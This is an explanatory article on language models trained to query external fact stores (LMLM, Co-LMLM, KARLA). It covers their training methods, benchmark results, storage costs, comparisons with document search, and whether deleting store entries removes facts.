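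To test how the model handles new facts, Verga and colleagues removed every Wikipedia passage that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer, along with the matching triples. After training, the model answered 38.7% of the questions correctly. When the researchers added the missing triples to the table, accuracy rose to 48.0%. A model that had the passages and triples from the start scored 56.5%, so adding the triples recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

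Replacing old facts was harder. Verga and colleagues changed the answer to every test question to a plausible alternative and edited the table to match. The model gave the new answer only 30% of the time, and made nearly twice as many errors as on the original questions. They attribute this to a conflict between the new triple and what the model's parameters hold. They left deleting facts to later work.

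### Training a model to look facts up

One way to avoid this conflict is to keep the facts out of the parameters from the start. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) tried this with models of up to 382 million parameters in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. The 2025 version, *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, used a different name for the design, but both names are abbreviated LMLM.

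An LMLM needs a training corpus in which the facts are marked. The researchers made one in three steps:

1. GPT-4o marked the facts in a small set of documents. Before each fact it inserted a lookup, consisting of an entity, a relation and the value to be returned.
2. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, deliberately trained only a little on these examples, scored the lookups. The researchers discarded the 10% that it found hardest to predict, many of which were badly formed or impossible to infer from the preceding text.
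3. A second Llama model learned from the remaining examples and marked up a Wikipedia corpus of about 3 billion tokens.

The sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" then becomes

Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.

The triples from all these lookups form the store, which has 54.6 million entries. The LMLM trains on the marked text with a modified loss:

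loss = −Σ mₜ · log p(tokenₜ | tokens so far)

The factor mₜ is 0 for the returned value and 1 for nearly everything else, so the model learns to write "Napoleon, Birth Date" but isn't trained to predict the date inside the brackets. The date in the sentence itself still counts toward the training loss, but the model can copy it from the text it has just read, so training on it hardly changes the parameters.

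When the finished model writes a lookup, it pauses while software searches the store and inserts the value, then continues the sentence. The store has no schema, and its entries use 8.5 million different relation names. The model's lookup may use "Birthday" for Napoleon when the store has "Birth Date", so the software compares sentence embeddings and returns the closest entry. If nothing is similar enough, it returns "unknown".

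### A small model with a large store

Zhao and colleagues compared each LMLM with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text without lookups. In one test, FActScore, the model writes short biographies and is scored on the share of their statements that a trusted source supports. For the T-REx facts from LAMA, one measure accepts an answer that appears in the first five words, and a stricter one, reported in the 2025 version, checks only the first token. They also used the 1,399 PopQA questions about rare entities, whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month.

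| Model | Parameters | FActScore | T-REx, first five words | T-REx, first token | PopQA, rare entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 382 million | 14.0 | 52.0 | 34.5 | 22.7 |
| LMLM | 382 million | 31.9 | 58.1 | 34.6 | 50.8 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 34.0 | 60.5 | 44.4 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 40.3 | 67.3 | 60.6 | 29.4 |

The LMLM nearly matched a model 18 times its size on biographies, but it gained almost nothing on the stricter T-REx measure, where three other LMLMs gained 4 to 5 points. The T-REx setup also favoured the LMLMs by forcing a lookup at the position of the answer.

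The biggest gain was on rare entities, where the LMLM also did much better than both Llama models. An ordinary model may need to see a fact a hundred or more times to learn it, whereas a fact can enter the store after appearing in the corpus once.

The comparison with Llama is uneven because these tests suit a model trained only on Wikipedia, while the Llama models were trained on much broader text. The parameter count also leaves out the store. At Lu and colleagues' rate of 67 parameters per triple, holding 54.6 million triples in a model would take about 3.7 billion parameters. The facts still take up space in the store, but the store is easier to fill and edit than a model's parameters.

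Zhao and colleagues also tried moving only some of the facts to the store, starting with those hardest for an ordinary model to learn. As they moved more facts, biographies became more accurate and scores on general language tests stayed about the same. In these small models, they found no group of facts that was better left in the parameters.

### Text spans instead of triples

Triples can't express all the factual information in a text, and writing each query takes time. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the triples with short pieces of text, such as a name, a date or a phrase, and the written queries with vectors.

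Co-LMLM generates a single marker just before a fact. The network's vector at that marker is the query, and software returns the stored text whose vector is closest. An editor can still read each entry and trace it to its source document.

Training has to teach the model to produce useful query vectors. For each marked fact, an annotation program writes a question that the fact answers. The model computes a vector f at the marker in the document and a vector q at the end of the question, and training adds this term to the usual loss:

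search loss = −log [ exp(f·q/τ) / Σₖ exp(f·qₖ/τ) ]

The sum covers all questions in the batch, and the constant τ controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from poor ones. The loss falls when f matches its own question better than the others. A second term does the same from question to document. Passages that need the same fact should end up with similar vectors, even if they share few words.

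Feldman and colleagues first built a store of 240 million items from Wikipedia, then one of 2.2 billion items that also covers 90 billion tokens of educational web pages. They also trained an improved version of the triple-based LMLM for comparison. All the models in this table have about 360 million parameters, were trained on Wikipedia, and, where they use a store, have one built from Wikipedia:

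| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA, rare entities | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 7.5 | 16.2 | 0.3 | 46.3 | 10.0 |
| LMLM with triples | 15.6 | 26.6 | 5.6 | 47.4 | 22.9 |
| Co-LMLM | 31.4 | 46.5 | 21.2 | 47.4 | 34.2 |
| Co-LMLM, store switched off | 6.0 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 27.4 | 18.7 |

Text spans did much better than triples on every test except T-REx. On PopQA, the triple-based model scored well below the 50.8 that Zhao and colleagues reported for theirs, possibly because they had rewritten the questions as sentences to complete.

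SimpleQA Verified has 1,000 deliberately difficult factual questions. A Co-LMLM also trained on web pages scored 21.7, about the same as GPT-4o mini and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the public leaderboard. But the benchmark is meant to measure what models can answer from their parameters, and Co-LMLM could look facts up in its store.

Most of Co-LMLM's remaining errors come from the search. It got 45 of 100 sampled PopQA questions wrong. In 32 of these, it searched for the answer but found the wrong text, and in 12 it never searched for the right fact. When asked who directed the film *The Photo*, it retrieved a description of a photographic magazine. When asked who wrote *Rage*, it named Bob Woodward, although the expected answer was Jonathan Kellerman. At least five books have that title, and a store of text spans lacks the unique identifiers that Wikidata would give them.

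### What the store costs

Co-LMLM's store takes up far more memory than its model. Feldman and colleagues compress each vector to 240 short codes in the Wikipedia store and 96 in the larger one. At one byte per code, the vectors take up about 58 gigabytes for the Wikipedia store's 240 million items and 211 gigabytes for the larger store's 2.2 billion, not counting the text. The model's 360 million parameters take up 0.7 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. A model with 29 billion parameters would need as much memory as the smaller store, but the store can sit in ordinary computer memory, which is cheaper than graphics card memory.

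Co-LMLM takes about 2 milliseconds to form a query, compared with 29 for a version that writes out a question. These times don't include the search itself.

The annotation also requires computing. Zhao and colleagues' annotator has 8 billion parameters, so running it over a corpus takes at least a third as much computing as training a model of that size on the same text. Feldman and colleagues reduced the computing needed by using two smaller programs, one that finds the facts and one with 1.5 billion parameters that writes the questions. In a check of 790 annotations, 76% were entirely correct, and the programs missed fewer than 3% of the facts.

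### Compared with searching documents

A developer could skip this annotation and give an ordinary model a search engine. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant documents and places them before the question. Zhao and colleagues tested this approach with four Wikipedia articles per question. On T-REx, retrieval-augmented generation scored 75.8, while an LMLM of the same size scored 58.7. The LMLM did better on rare PopQA entities (52.0 against 37.5) and on biographies (23.9 against 20.1).

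T-REx favours document search because its sentences come from Wikipedia, so the search can often find the exact sentence the model has to complete. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of document search, since the model that used it was OpenAI's original GPT-2, which had different training text.

Feldman and colleagues ran a cleaner test, in which both models had trained on the same web pages and Wikipedia articles. The search returned four passages of 100 words each:

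| Model with about 360 million parameters | TriviaQA | PopQA, rare entities | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
| Ordinary model with document search | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM with document search | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |

Document search scored higher than the fact store on TriviaQA and T-REx, while the fact store scored higher on rare entities and difficult questions. Using both gave the best score on all four tests. The document search used simple word matching, and a better method could narrow Co-LMLM's lead. Small models are also poor at finding the answer in long passages, which matters less when the store returns only a name or a date. Larger models may benefit more from document search.

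### Starting from an existing knowledge base

The LMLM and Co-LMLM build their stores from the training text, so the stores can contain errors from the text or the annotators. A company that already has a curated knowledge base may want the model to use that instead. *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) presents a method for this case. It fine-tunes Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to query YAGO, a general knowledge base, or PrimeKG, a biomedical one.

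GPT-5 mini wrote KARLA's training text from the knowledge base, about 37,000 paragraphs for YAGO, with a query before each fact. As in an LMLM, the returned values don't count towards the loss. KARLA has one special token for each of YAGO's 99 relations, so it can't query a relation that doesn't exist. An entity linker matches the subject of each query to an entry, which brings back the risk of wrong links. A tenth of the training queries fail by design, to teach the model to continue from its own parameters.

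Crespin and colleagues used perplexity to measure how well the models predicted new paragraphs written from the knowledge bases. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. KARLA's figures include the loss from writing the queries.

| Qwen 3 model | Trained on the same text without queries, YAGO | KARLA, YAGO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 8.79 | 7.09 |
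| 1.7 billion | 7.28 | 6.05 |
| 4 billion | 6.27 | 5.32 |
| 8 billion | 5.77 | 5.08 |

Each KARLA model did slightly better than the next larger model without queries, so on this text the knowledge base helped at least as much as doubling the model's size. The test text contains many facts that YAGO can supply, so the benefit would probably be smaller on ordinary text. The gain also shrank as the models grew, from 1.70 to 0.69.

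KARLA starts from models that already hold many facts, but Crespin and colleagues report that it follows the knowledge base when an entry contradicts what the model learned earlier. Updates may still need care, because KARLA picks at random when a query has several answers. If the knowledge base lists both Biden and Trump as president, KARLA could return either.

KBLaM, an earlier system, also adds a knowledge base to a trained model. It turns each triple into a pair of vectors and feeds all of them into the model's attention layers, so editors can change triples without retraining. Crespin and colleagues point out that the model has to compare its text with the whole knowledge base at every step, which limits KBLaM to small knowledge bases. KARLA, LMLM and Co-LMLM retrieve only the facts they query.

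### Does deleting an entry delete the fact?

If the parameters hold no facts, a developer can remove a fact by deleting its database entry. Zhao and colleagues tested this with TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors, by deleting the entries for 5% of the data. On the deleted facts, a statistical test could not distinguish the model from one that had never been trained on them, and the model's other abilities did not suffer. NPO, which removes facts by further training, made the model worse at other questions. However, the test used a one-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned to use lookups, not an LMLM trained from scratch, and the invented authors had never appeared in its pre-training.

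With its store switched off, the 382-million-parameter LMLM still completed 38.5% of the T-REx sentences about real facts correctly, compared with 52.0% for the ordinary model. It may have guessed some of these answers from names or wording, as BERT did in the LAMA tests. Others may come from facts that the annotator missed.

Raeesi and Roed (July 2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, examined the same LMLM fact by fact. They asked about each fact with the full store, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and all lookups switched off. The last test shows what remains in the parameters. They used the released store and 12 small ones of their own about countries, politicians and sports, and asked each question in six ways.

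With lookups off, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of 12,228 tests. That figure probably understates what the parameters hold, because the audit counted only exact matches. When the model completed sentences about countries from the simplest store, none of its 100 answers matched exactly, but on average they contained 18% of the words in the right answers. The model may therefore sometimes have written the right answer along with other words.

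The model gave deleted answers more often with lookups on. It gave 0.7% of them with the released store and 13.6% with stores that contained near-duplicates. For example, after the researchers deleted (United States, Capital, Washington, D.C.), the search found (Government of United States, Seat of Government, Washington, D.C.) and returned the same answer. In other cases, the search returned a related but wrong entry, such as New York City, the country's largest city.

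The problem is larger than the 13.6% average suggests. In one of the three stores with near-duplicates, the model could answer almost nothing even before the deletion. In the store about countries, it still gave about 35% of the deleted answers, down from about 58% before the deletion. Raeesi and Roed conclude that how thorough a deletion is depends mainly on whoever manages the database.

Similarly, an editor who updates the president in one entry has to find every other entry that implies the old answer. Co-LMLM could make this harder, because it stores a separate item for each marked fact in the corpus, and thousands of web pages may name the same president. Wikidata avoids much of this duplication by keeping one page for each entity and a fixed set of relations.

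### What is unproven at larger scale

The models trained from scratch to use a fact store have at most 382 million parameters. KARLA reaches 8 billion, but by fine-tuning models that had already memorised facts. Nobody has compared a large LMLM with an ordinary model of the same size that can search documents, though a developer would have to choose between them.

The size of the store could become a problem. Feldman and colleagues' 90 billion tokens of web pages produced about 2 billion items, or one for every 45 tokens. At that rate, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would produce about 330 billion items, whose compressed vectors would take up more than 30 terabytes. Merging items that state the same fact would reduce this and make updates easier, but the search would have to remain accurate in a store 150 times larger than any tested so far. The only increase they tested, from 240 million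 to 2.2 billion items, was encouraging. It hardly affected how well Co-LMLM predicted simple Wikipedia articles, and it improved predictions on web pages.

It is also unclear whether a model can reason well about facts stored outside its parameters. After training on web pages, Co-LMLM averaged 55.1 on five tests of common sense and school science, and the ordinary model averaged 55.0. When the training text was Wikipedia alone, Co-LMLM scored 1.2 points lower than the ordinary model. These tests need little factual knowledge, and none of these experiments tested harder questions where the model has to use the result of one lookup to write the next, such as who is married to the current president.

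Developers also fine-tune nearly every model after pre-training, for example to make it follow instructions. Co-LMLM computes the vectors in its store with its own network, so fine-tuning can change the queries until they no longer match the stored vectors. The developer could recompute the whole store after each round of training, but Feldman and colleagues leave open how to adapt it with less computation. A store of triples written as text avoids this mismatch because the search vectors come from a separate program, which doesn't change when the model does.
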